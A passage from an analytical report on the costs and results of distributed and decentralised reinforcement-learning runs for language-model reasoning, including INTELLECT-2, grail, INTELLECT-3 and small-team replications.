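The results in *AuroraRL* are less reassuring. The paper tests Prime-RL, an RL system from the start-up Prime Intellect, with different maximum lags. After 800 steps with a 4-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2024 AIME was 73% with a lag of one update, 67% with two and 63% with four. On an easier set of 500 maths problems, the score fell by less than two points. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the ten-point gap is about three problems. The experiments also differ in training data and length.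 Song and colleagues' budget is an upper limit, and most of their rollouts were probably fresher than it allows.

Settling the disagreement would save little money. Raising the staleness budget from three to six would cut the required workers by about a third, but workers are a small part of the bill in the 8-billion-parameter test, so it would save around 6%. A developer who is unsure about quality could keep the rollouts fresh and pay for the extra cards.

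### Gaming cards at 8 and 32 billion parameters

At 8 billion parameters, the baseline used eight A100s at Google's price of $3.06 an hour each. ECHO-2 used four A100s as the learner and RTX 5090s, at $0.35 an hour each, for the rollouts. A separate test in which Song and colleagues made workers fail suggests that eight RTX 5090s were just enough to keep the learner busy. With eight, ECHO-2's hourly bill is about $15.04, against $24.48 for the baseline. ECHO-2's steps took 8% longer, so it saved about 34% per step, within the reported range of 33–36%.

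The learner accounts for $12.24 of that $15.04, or 81%. It alone costs 54% of the baseline's bill, so cheaper gaming cards can save little more on a run of this kind. Even free rollout cards would have raised the saving only from 34% to 46%.

ECHO-2's saving depends heavily on Google's high price for the A100. *AuroraRL* paid smaller providers $15.88 an hour for four H100s and eight A100s, or roughly a dollar an hour for each A100. ECHO-2 would save about 27% with A100s at $2 an hour, about 8% at $1, and nothing below roughly 82 cents. However, the A100s in *AuroraRL* had ordinary networking, and a learner's GPUs may cost more.

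The test at 32 billion parameters used a different baseline, Prime-RL, which already generates rollouts on separate GPUs. Song and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, for 100 steps with ECHO-2 and with Prime-RL. Both used eight H100s as the learner. Prime-RL generated rollouts on ten more H100s in the same data centre, and ECHO-2 used the 76 scattered RTX 5090s described in the previous section. The Prime-RL run cost $1,914 and the ECHO-2 run cost $1,826, and their rewards followed each other closely.

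The formula reproduces this result. Rollouts made up 56% of Prime-RL's bill, and the gaming cards produced them for 92% of the original price, so the new bill is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 0.95 of the old one. Free rollouts would have cut the bill by 56%, but at this model size the cards had lost most of their price advantage.

Song and colleagues warn against comparing 4.6% directly with 33–36%. They argue that the larger figure combines the gain from moving generation off the learner's GPUs with the gain from the scheduling and delivery methods, while the 4.6% reflects only the latter. They also note that Prime-RL had an ideal network, and that over the internet its delivery costs would grow with the number of workers. But a developer can separate generation from training inside one data centre, as Prime-RL did, so the first gain doesn't depend on dispersal. The 32-billion-parameter test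 is therefore the fairer comparison for judging whether distant gaming cards beat nearby H100s, and in that test they were only slightly cheaper. Both figures count only GPU rent and leave out network charges.

### On-demand servers in several clouds

AuroraRL reduces network traffic by sending only the weights that change. RL for reasoning uses such small learning steps that, at the sixteen-bit precision the workers use, only about 1% of the weights change in each update. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduces each transfer from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes without altering the result. In tests with the learner in the United States and the workers in Canada, training speed came within 1.3% to 8.9% of the estimate for a single data centre. Sending all the weights every time made training 2.4 to 9.5 times slower.

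*AuroraRL* calculated the single-data-centre figures in that comparison by taking the timings from its own runs and replacing the slow transfers with fast ones. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much time distance adds, but comparing costs also requires a price for the hypothetical cluster, and the result depends on how that price is chosen.

For the 14-billion-parameter model, AuroraRL used six H100s and twelve A100s. Two A100s do about as much as one H100, so this hardware was equivalent to about twelve H100s. Because reserved clusters come in blocks of eight, the comparison uses the price of sixteen H100s but the speed of about twelve. Using the price of twelve would lower the gain from 1.59 to about 1.19 times the tokens per dollar, a saving of about 16%. The gain for the smaller model was nearly the same, at 1.21.

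The 8-billion-parameter comparison needs no rounding, but it uses a price of $19.92 an hour for eight H100s in a reserved cluster with a fast network between servers. Eight H100s fit in one server with fast links between them, so a run of this size doesn't use that network. The same provider charges about $1.94 per GPU-hour without it, or $15.50 an hour for eight. At that price the single server would deliver about 6% more tokens per dollar than AuroraRL's scattered set, so the scattered set's advantage came from avoiding the charge for the network.

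A more efficient single-site system would also narrow the gap. RLBoost and the smaller ECHO-2 experiment both used verl as the baseline. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans which GPUs do which job and when. It reports steps up to 2.48 times faster than verl's, with a median speedup of 1.49 times. The tests used an older RL algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how well each attempt is going, so the planner had more work to schedule than it would with GRPO. The gain may therefore be smaller for GRPO, and a dispersed system could adopt some of the same improvements in its learner.

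### Above 100 billion parameters

None of the three groups trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters. Song and colleagues lacked the compute for a 70-billion-parameter model, and *AuroraRL* gives the same reason for not testing mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. The savings for the largest open-weight models therefore have to be extrapolated from smaller ones.

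Sending the weights may not be the main obstacle. *AuroraRL* found that one update changed 1.85% of the weights in a 72-billion-parameter model, roughly the same order of magnitude as in small models. If updates to a two-terabyte model compressed in the same proportion as those to the 8-billion-parameter model, each delivery would be about 26 gigabytes and take three and a half minutes at one gigabit per second. According to *AuroraRL*, updates to mixture-of-experts models should compress even further, because each one changes only the experts that the model used. Song and colleagues note that the learner's updates also take longer as models grow, which leaves more time for delivery.

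The price of suitable GPUs is a larger problem. A model this large needs servers with several data-centre GPUs, and scattered servers of this kind cost 16–29% less than a reserved cluster (see the previous section). With g at 0.73, that cuts 12–21% from the whole bill, before any loss from idle time or discarded rollouts. A developer can get part of this saving without scattering, by renting Hyperbolic's cheaper servers, which lack the fast network, at a single site.

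With the 71.5% discount that Lai and colleagues cite for spot prices at the big clouds, the formula gives a much larger saving of 52%. That figure applies only to a developer who would otherwise have paid those clouds' reserved prices for the whole run and who can find enough complete eight-GPU spot servers at once.

*AuroraRL* describes only one very large dispersed run, Cursor's Composer 2, and does not give its cost. Besides its GPUs, the run used CPUs in four regions to host hundreds of thousands of software environments in which the model practised coding, and it kept going through partial outages. The job was too large for any single region, so a developer working at that scale may have to scatter the rollouts whether or not it saves money.

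## What have runs spread over the internet achieved, and how far could they grow?

In most of the dispersed runs described so far, one developer rented all the machines. Several projects instead let strangers contribute GPUs over the internet, as volunteers or for payment in cryptocurrency. The first large RL run of this kind trained INTELLECT-2, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in May 2025. Published accounts show no larger open RL run since.

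### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained with a good deal of RL and that Song and colleagues used in their larger test. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the learner ran on a trusted cluster while outsiders' machines generated the rollouts.

Anyone could join the INTELLECT-2 run, and Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, lists four RTX 3090s, gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, as enough to take part. The run itself seems to have used bigger cards. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), which summarizes an interview with the company's chief executive, Vincent Weisser, reports that the run used H100s and A100s and that 3090s were planned for the next one. Epoch AI counts more than 800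 nodes (separate machines). The INTELLECT-2 paper's acknowledgements name only 18 contributors, mostly by pseudonym, and two of the names look like those of its own authors. If that list is nearly complete, a few people supplied the computing power, each with many machines.

Contributors who want credit for little work can run a smaller model, stop answers early or pick easy problems. The system therefore assigned problems by a fixed formula and made each worker record a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Validators ran a sample of the finished text through the correct model and compared fingerprints, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The system penalised and expelled any machine that submitted a rejected file.

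Sending the 62-gigabyte model to all the workers took 14 minutes on average. In the main run the workers needed another 29 minutes to produce a full batch of checked rollouts, so the batch was ready 43 minutes after the learner began sending new weights. The learner took 21 minutes per step, and Jaghouar and colleagues let rollouts lag by two steps, or 42 minutes, so its GPUs had little idle time. Before the run they had tested lags of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seen no loss in training reward. *AuroraRL* later found lower competition scores at a lag of four steps, but with a different model and measure.

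The paper reports that rollouts used 4 to 4.5 times as many FLOP as learning. Since generating a token takes about a third of the FLOP of training on it, a ratio of four implies that workers generated twelve tokens for each one the learner used. The system deliberately discarded some tokens by dropping every group of 16 attempts that had all succeeded or all failed, and it kept sampling until the batch was full. This filter seems unlikely to explain discarding eleven tokens in twelve, so the ratio may instead describe the capacity of the GPUs assigned to each task.

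Each step used 4,096 rollouts, a sixteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Prime Intellect ran its experiments over two weeks, enough time for about 900 steps. If rollouts averaged 6,000 tokens, the middle of the main run's target range, the model trained on at most about 23 billion tokens, roughly a ninetieth of R1's two trillion.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
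| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

The largest gain, on the 2024 AIME, is less than one problem out of 30. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which earlier RL had already improved a great deal, and suggest that a newer base model or better training tasks would help. Earlier RL may also have made QwQ-32B fragile. It was less stable in training than another model built on the same pretrained model, and in their trial runs models collapsed soon after a warning sign that appeared at around 150 steps. A second aim, teaching the model to keep to a length the user requests, mostly failed. The reward fell by 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens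 an answer was off the requested length, but the runs ended before the model had learned to match it.

INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that a learner can train a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from untrusted machines. Its reasoning gains were small, and there was no identical run in one data centre to compare it with, so it is only weak evidence about how much this kind of training improves reasoning.

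INTELLECT-2 is usually said to have cost about $100,000, but the only traceable source for that figure is TBPN Digest's summary of the Weisser interview. Neither the paper nor Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) gives a cost. Over two weeks, $100,000 is about $300 an hour, or 37 cents an hour for each of 800 nodes. That would pay for one gaming card per node but is far too little for an H100. So most nodes must have stayed only briefly, or the figure leaves out GPU time that contributors donated. It also excludes whatever Alibaba spent on QwQ-32B.

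### What came after

The best-documented successor is much smaller. Covenant AI, a developer on the Bittensor network, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths in a system called grail. Bittensor pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, and is divided into subnets, each with its own task and token. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes how contributors, called miners, generate rollouts in six-minute windows while one central learner updates the model. A single A100 running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts per window. The top miner produced over 7,000, about as many as 55 A100s would.

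The miners also cheated in ways that fingerprints could not catch. Some had a smaller model write the answer, then ran the correct model over the finished text to get valid fingerprints. Others slipped hints or the answer into the opening words, so the model no longer needed to reason. Covenant AI responded by checking how probable each token was under the correct model, since tokens chosen by another model show a different pattern of probabilities. According to TAO Daily's *Grail v0 Signals a New Era for Decentralized AI Post Training*, the trained model matched one trained with TRL, a standard single-site RL library. TAO Daily is a trade site that covers Bittensor, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

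Like AuroraRL, grail sends only the weights that change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes the method, and TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports updates of about 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

Another network, Gensyn, runs RL Swarm for reasoning tasks and CodeZero for coding. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) reports that by May 2026 anyone could join either without a waiting list. The table compares these runs with two dispersed runs from the previous section that were closed to outsiders.

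| RL run | Parameters | Where the rollouts came from | Compute | Result | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Over 800 nodes | About $100,000, unconfirmed | Up to 2.2 points above its starting model | Yes |
| grail-v0 | 1.5 billion | Token-paid miners, number unclear | Three to four times the rollouts the learner could use | Matched a single-site library, by a trade site's account | Yes |
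| Gensyn RL Swarm and CodeZero | Unclear | Participants' own machines | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | 32 billion | 76 marketplace RTX 5090s | 100 steps for $1,826 | Same reward as nearby H100s | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Just over 1 trillion | GPUs in three regions | Unclear | Commercial coding model | No |

Companies have therefore done larger dispersed RL runs that are closed to outsiders, but no documented run that outsiders can join has been larger than INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one cluster, and Intel Capital, an investor, says the company plans "ever-larger compute clusters" and larger RL runs. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of decentralised RL by 0xjacobzhao, covers Nous Research and Gradient alongside Gensyn and grail, but the largest Nous run in Epoch AI's review, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, was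 for pretraining, not RL.

The big open runs of 2026 were pretraining too. In March, Covenant AI released a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). It scored near Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. In July, *Agora* (2026) described Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days by 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs. 0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier record, a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025. The company's press release is weak evidence for this claim, and when it was published, the company was retraining the model in public and had not yet released the new weights.

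### How much scattered compute could a network pool?

In December 2025, Epoch AI asked how large training runs spread over the internet could become. Its figures are almost entirely for pretraining, and INTELLECT-2 is the main RL example.

The largest decentralised pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimated compute for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest decentralised network then active, Covenant AI's Templar, delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a 300th of what a frontier data centre could deliver.

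The largest decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew fivefold a year. The gap therefore shrinks about fourfold a year and would close in about five and a half years, in mid-2031, if both trends hold.

Whether growth can last that long depends on how much hardware a network could attract. About 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips existed at the time, and the largest data centre held under 2% of them. There are enough chips, but their owners may not offer them, so Epoch AI looked at two older networks to gauge how much people will contribute.

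Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4's training needed. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024), written for Pluralis, puts the peak at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in full precision, which would halve the total. Both figures are at most three times Templar's rate, and Long describes the peak as temporary.

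Bitcoin is an example of how much computing hardware payment can attract. A mining company told investors that each unit of mining capacity costs $30 million to build, and the network had about 943 units, which puts the infrastructure's value at about $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this would buy about one gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining chips can't train models, so the comparison is only about money. Long compares electricity instead and gets a far bigger number, because Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022. But mining machines cost far less per watt than AI chips, so the comparison by money is safer.

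These two cases leave room for 50 to 5,000 times more compute per run than in late 2025. Epoch AI concluded that fast growth could last three to six years, which fits fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap with frontier training closes. But the time to reach a fixed ceiling depends on how fast the networks themselves grow. At 20-fold a year, they would reach it in 1.3 to 2.8 years, between early 2027 and late 2028. If frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, it would by then be more than ten times above even the Bitcoin ceiling. This correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that these networks will not catch up this decade.

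The runs of 2026 also fall short of the trend. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, no more than the top of Epoch AI's range, and Pluralis-8B used about 3 × 10²², below the bottom of it. If the frontier kept to its fivefold pace, the gap had widened from 1,000-fold to more than 3,000-fold by the autumn. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan in April to train a model 14 times the size of Covenant-72B in about four weeks. This does not show a return to the trend, because the run was only planned and parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute.

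Pluralis-8B also shows how much a run's computing power depends on the kind of contributor. Its 330 nodes averaged about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 1/40,000 of Epoch AI's frontier data centre. BlockEden.xyz describes Covenant-72B's contributors as anonymous miners on home internet connections, but Clark reports about 20 participants with eight B200s each, hardware that few homes have.

RL would avoid one of the inefficiencies in these estimates. When machines pretrain a model separately and merge their results occasionally, quality falls as the number of machines grows, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times the FLOP of a single cluster. Rollouts do not need merging, so an RL run can add workers without that loss. However, memory limits both how much RL gets out of each GPU and which GPUs can take part. There has been one large open RL run, in 2025, and small ones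 since, so RL has no growth rate to extrapolate from.

### Who pays the contributors

A volunteer who lends an idle GPU pays for the electricity and gives up the rent the card could have earned. If the card would otherwise sit unused, this compute is cheap for everyone involved. Long adds that home machines need none of the cooling that takes up about 40% of a data centre's operating costs, though households pay more for power and still have to get rid of the heat. The 2026 rise in rents made it more expensive to donate time on data-centre cards. Long's case rests on scale rather than price, as he expects paid networks to gather more compute than any company and therefore train better models.

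Bittensor pays with tokens that it creates each day. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that the daily issue halved in December 2025 to 3,600 TAO, and that only subnets attracting more investment than they lose receive any. In April 2026 one TAO was worth about $294, so the daily issue was worth about $1.06 million. Covenant-72B's 160 or so B200s would have rented for about $19,000 a day at January prices, roughly 2% of the value of the daily issue. Covenant AI could thus train on hardware it paid little for, while people who bought TAO bore the cost, since every new token dilutes the ones they hold. B200s cost about the same to run whoever pays, so the subsidy does not show that the compute was cheap.

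Grail pays miners from a fixed pot, and a miner's share rises faster than its output, so one large operator earns more than several small ones with the same total output. Templar Research chose this rule to stop people from splitting into many identities, but it also favours professionals over hobbyists. The miners produced three to four times as many rollouts as the learner could use. The surplus cost the network nothing extra because the pot was fixed, but somebody still paid for the GPU time. If each rollout costs as much to generate as it would on rented GPUs, using only a quarter to a third of them makes each usable rollout three to four times as expensive.

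A subsidy of this kind can also disappear quickly. On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, and TAO fell 15% before partly recovering, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending the team's token payments, which were its income according to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre*. Steeves denied that he could do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* reports that grail's token fell 68% and Templar's fell 57.5%. MyToken is a weak source for exact figures, but anyone generating rollouts for those tokens would have lost much of their pay within hours while their GPU bill stayed the same.

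The token price also limits how far such a network can grow. If Bittensor stopped paying for everything else it does, its entire daily issue of TAO, valued at April's price, would rent about 5,200 B200s at Nebius's October price of $8.50 an hour. Counting each B200 as four H100s, which is generous, that is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 300,000 in the largest data centre at the end of 2025.

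*Agora* proposes replacing the subsidy by letting contributors keep the value of the model they train and paying them from its earnings. This needs a model that customers will pay for when free open-weight models are available, and an 8.6-billion-parameter model is far from that. The proposal is also hard to combine with publishing the weights, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2, because anyone can then run the model without paying the people who trained it.

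## What reasoning gains have small teams reproduced, and for how much?

INTELLECT-2, the largest open dispersed RL run, barely improved on its starting model. Most small teams have trained at a single site, and many report larger gains. Their budgets range from about $40 to perhaps $1.5 million, and their results from no improvement to scores close to those of the best open-weight models.

### DeepSeek's published cost

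Small teams usually measure themselves against DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek gave the cost of its RL in the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first applied RL directly to the V3 base model to produce R1-Zero. This took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Training R1 itself took another 80 hours on the same machines, and DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours generating example answers for it to imitate. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. At October 2026's average neocloud price for an H100, the same hours would cost about $400,000.

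R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%.

The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3 and of DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model, which used A100s. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of V3 at about $6 million. Outside estimates range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

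DeepSeek's figures also correct Epoch AI's earlier reconstruction, which put the RL at about $1 million and two trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, rather than 64 at each of 1,024. Over 10,400 steps, that makes 5.3 million attempts, about 1% of the reconstruction's number. At Epoch AI's assumed average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, R1-Zero would have trained on about 21 billion tokens. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the total would have been about 210 billion. The GPU-hours support the lower figures, because producing two trillion tokens in 101,000 GPU-hours would have required 5,500 tokens per second from every GPU, leaving no time for the learner's work.

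INTELLECT-2's 23 billion tokens were therefore about as many as R1-Zero's, not a ninetieth as many. This makes a short run a less likely explanation for INTELLECT-2's small gain.

### The academic replications of 2025

Within months of R1's release, university groups and open projects were running the same kind of training on much smaller models. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares many of the resulting models on the same six maths benchmarks and gives a cost for each model. Some of the costs come from the developers, and the rest are estimates based on the published training scripts and the on-demand prices of RunPod, a GPU cloud.

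The SimpleRL-Zoo project applied GRPO to ten base models. About $600 of training raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 35.1% to 41.0%. The same amount raised a maths-specialised version of that model from 22.9% to 46.1% but did not improve Mistral-7B. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project spent about $6,300 on Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.5%.

On the larger 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, spending far more brought little extra gain. SimpleRL-Zoo raised the average from 35.3% to 40.9% for $5,737. Open-Reasoner-Zero spent $103,000, about eighteen times as much, and raised it to 43.6%, 2.7 points higher.

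The academic runs reproduced the effect of RL on maths scores, but none of these models came near R1-Zero on hard problems. The best of them scored 18.8% on the 2024 AIME. The test settings may explain part of the gap. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.7%, oddly below the 4.6% of the 7-billion-parameter version, which could come from something like a tight limit on answer length.

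The same paper describes ReasonMaxxer, a method that gets most of these gains without an RL loop. The base model attempts 150 problems 20 times each, and the developer keeps 50 that it solves only some of the time. The method then finds the few points in each attempt where the model was uncertain about the next token. Training adjusts a small add-on to the frozen model, called a LoRA adapter, so that the model favours the choices that led to correct answers and avoids those that led to wrong ones.

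This cost between $4 and $25 per model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 47.2%, compared with 48.5% for the $6,300 RL run. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 44.0%, slightly more than the $103,000 run. Some of the RL costs are estimates by researchers promoting a rival method, but estimation errors are unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference. Much of the gain in the academic runs probably came from using the base model's existing abilities more reliably. A small team can get that kind of gain very cheaply, with or without scattered GPUs.

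### Cheaper runs through better scoring

In 2026, small teams moved on from maths problems to tasks that are harder to score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training an agent to search the web and answer research questions. These answers have no single correct form, so they are scored with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The developers derive the rubric from a tree of supporting evidence.

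The whole DeepRubric project cost about $1,700, including 750 GPU-hours of RL on eight A100s and $180 for calls to commercial models. An earlier open agent, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000. The paper attributes the savings to more detailed scoring, which let the model reach competitive results after 140 updates instead of 1,900. The two projects used different hardware and search tools, so rollout counts are a fairer comparison than price. DR Tulu needed 6.8 times as many rollouts as DeepRubric.

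That is a reduction of 85%, whereas the tests of dispersed RL described earlier cut the bill by at most 37%. A better way of scoring attempts can save a small team much more than generating them somewhere cheaper.

DeepRubric stopped improving after about one pass through its 9,000 training tasks, and further training sometimes made it worse, so the developers doubled the number of tasks before trying a longer run.

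*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports even smaller budgets for medical questions that involve images. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cost $193 with ordinary GRPO and $215 with a method that also scores each reasoning step. Each pass through the data required about 107,000 calls to a pay-per-use judge model. Open-source judges gave worse results, so these low-budget runs still depended on access to a stronger proprietary model.

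### INTELLECT-3

The best-documented large run by a small developer is INTELLECT-3, released in late 2025 by Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2. It started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight base model from Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for each token. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. Prime Intellect used one cluster of 512 H200s, with a fast network between its 64 servers, for about two months, including trial runs and the final training.

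The team began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The main stage was one pass over about 217 billion tokens of examples whose reasoning was written by a later version of DeepSeek-R1. A smaller stage taught the model to use tools and to keep track of long tasks.

RL came next, with tasks in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. More than 4,000 isolated environments ran at once to test the model's code. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, with up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. The system dropped problems that the model always solved or always failed. A step took about 25 minutes on 480 GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $400 a step, or ten cents an attempt, compared with about four cents an attempt for R1-Zero.

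Senghaas and colleagues used the same tests to compare their model with Z.ai's finished version of the same base model and with larger open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Benchmark | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai's version) | INTELLECT-3 | Difference | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | 90.8 | +6.2 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 88.0 | +6.0 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 | +7.8 | 71.6 |
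| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 74.4 | +1.1 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 | +1.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 | +8.0 | 84.6 |

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's version on every test. It also beat GLM-4.5, a model three times its size, at maths and programming. The six-point gain on the AIME is only about two problems, but it appears in both years. The improvement on the two hardest science tests was small.

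RL cannot explain the whole difference, because the comparison is between two companies' complete post-training. Imitating DeepSeek's model must have contributed, though INTELLECT-3 beat that model by 7.6 points on the 2024 AIME and 14.6 on the 2025 AIME. Scores were still rising when the RL run ended, and Senghaas and colleagues expected more training to raise them further.

They give no cost. If all 512 GPUs had been in use for 60 days, the total would be about 740,000 GPU-hours, five times DeepSeek's figure for R1. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $1.5 million, but this is a rough estimate because the actual rent is unknown. Prime Intellect is also only relatively small, since it announced in 2026 that it had raised more than $150 million in total.

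INTELLECT-3 was a plausible candidate for dispersal. During RL, 44 of its 60 servers (73%) generated rollouts, the same share as in the earlier cost examples, so scattered servers might have cut the RL cost by 12–21%. The team chose one cluster even though it had already built a system for distant workers. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 212 gigabytes, too much for a gaming card or even one H200. Sending all the weights over a one-gigabit line would take 28 minutes, longer than a training step, though sending only the changes would be much faster.

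The system also accepted stale rollouts, up to eight updates old, which is twice the lag at which *AuroraRL* found lower competition scores. In early trials with a lag of eight, training collapsed with one RL algorithm and stayed stable with another, so the safe limit depends on the algorithm as well as the model. Workers switched to new weights as soon as an update was ready, even in the middle of an attempt. Without this, each step took more than twice as long.

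### Renting the whole process

A developer can also avoid renting GPUs. Prime Intellect said in its model's launch post, *INTELLECT-3*, that it would offer its training system as a hosted service, and MPost's *Prime Intellect Lab Goes Live As General Availability Platform* describes the result. The customer supplies the tasks and the scoring, picks a base model and writes a short configuration file. The provider runs the rollouts and the learner, then returns a LoRA adapter. Because the base model stays frozen, one copy can serve several customers' adapters, which helps keep small jobs cheap.

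Hosted training lowers the minimum up-front commitment more than dispersed training does, because customers don't need a cluster, a minimum rental period or engineers who can keep a distributed system running. Prime Intellect says customers started more than 10,000 training runs during the trial period. The company also claims over $100 million in annualized revenue from more than 6,000 customers, but this includes GPU rental and running finished models.

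Its best-known success is Fast Ask, a model that finds answers in spreadsheets for the financial-software company Ramp. Geist and Brown (2026) describe the project in *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training*, on Ramp's website. The starting model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Training used synthetic business workbooks with 14 types of question, such as the revenue for a region over three months. Some workbooks contained decoy sheets or misleading summaries. The model could use three tools and had 15 turns to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, with up to 0.1 more for using few steps and 0.05 for being concise.

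Training took 100 steps and about 26 hours. Accuracy on questions kept out of training rose from 56.25% to 66.25%, according to the score table in Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search*. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's most capable models in early 2026, scored 61.88%, and Fast Ask answered 27% faster.

Both accounts come from people involved in the project. Brown, who co-wrote Ramp's account, also wrote Prime Intellect's library for building training tasks and is an author of the INTELLECT-3 report. Fast Ask's lead over Opus is small. All the published scores are whole multiples of 1/160, and if the test had 160 questions, the lead was seven questions, which could easily be due to chance. The test questions were of the same types as the training questions, and every model ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have hurt Opus more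 than the others. Geist and Brown attribute most of the improvement to correctly formatted answers and fewer wasted steps. The project gave Ramp a fast, accurate tool for one job, but it provides little evidence about general reasoning.

In a second company claim, this one about longer work, Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company and Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 2,500 office tasks. After about 11 hours on 128 GB200 GPUs, the model's score on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, rose from 34.0% to 57.7%. That is about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly $12,000 at Nebius's October price for the similar B200. This estimate excludes building and checking the tasks, which may well have cost more than the computing.

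### The runs in order of budget

The table lists these runs by cost. Scores marked "average" are from the six maths benchmarks in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. The other entries use different tests, so the gains are not comparable from row to row. DeepSeek is not a small team but is included for reference.

| Run and starting model | Cost or compute | Result | Dispersed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (2025), distilled R1, 1.5 billion parameters | $42 | Average 31.9 → 31.4 | No |
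| *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B | $193–215 | Step-by-step scoring beat ordinary GRPO on medical questions | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | $600 | Average 22.9 → 46.1 | No |
| DeepRubric (2026), web-research agent | $1,700; 750 A100-hours of RL | Competitive with a run costing over $30,000 | No |
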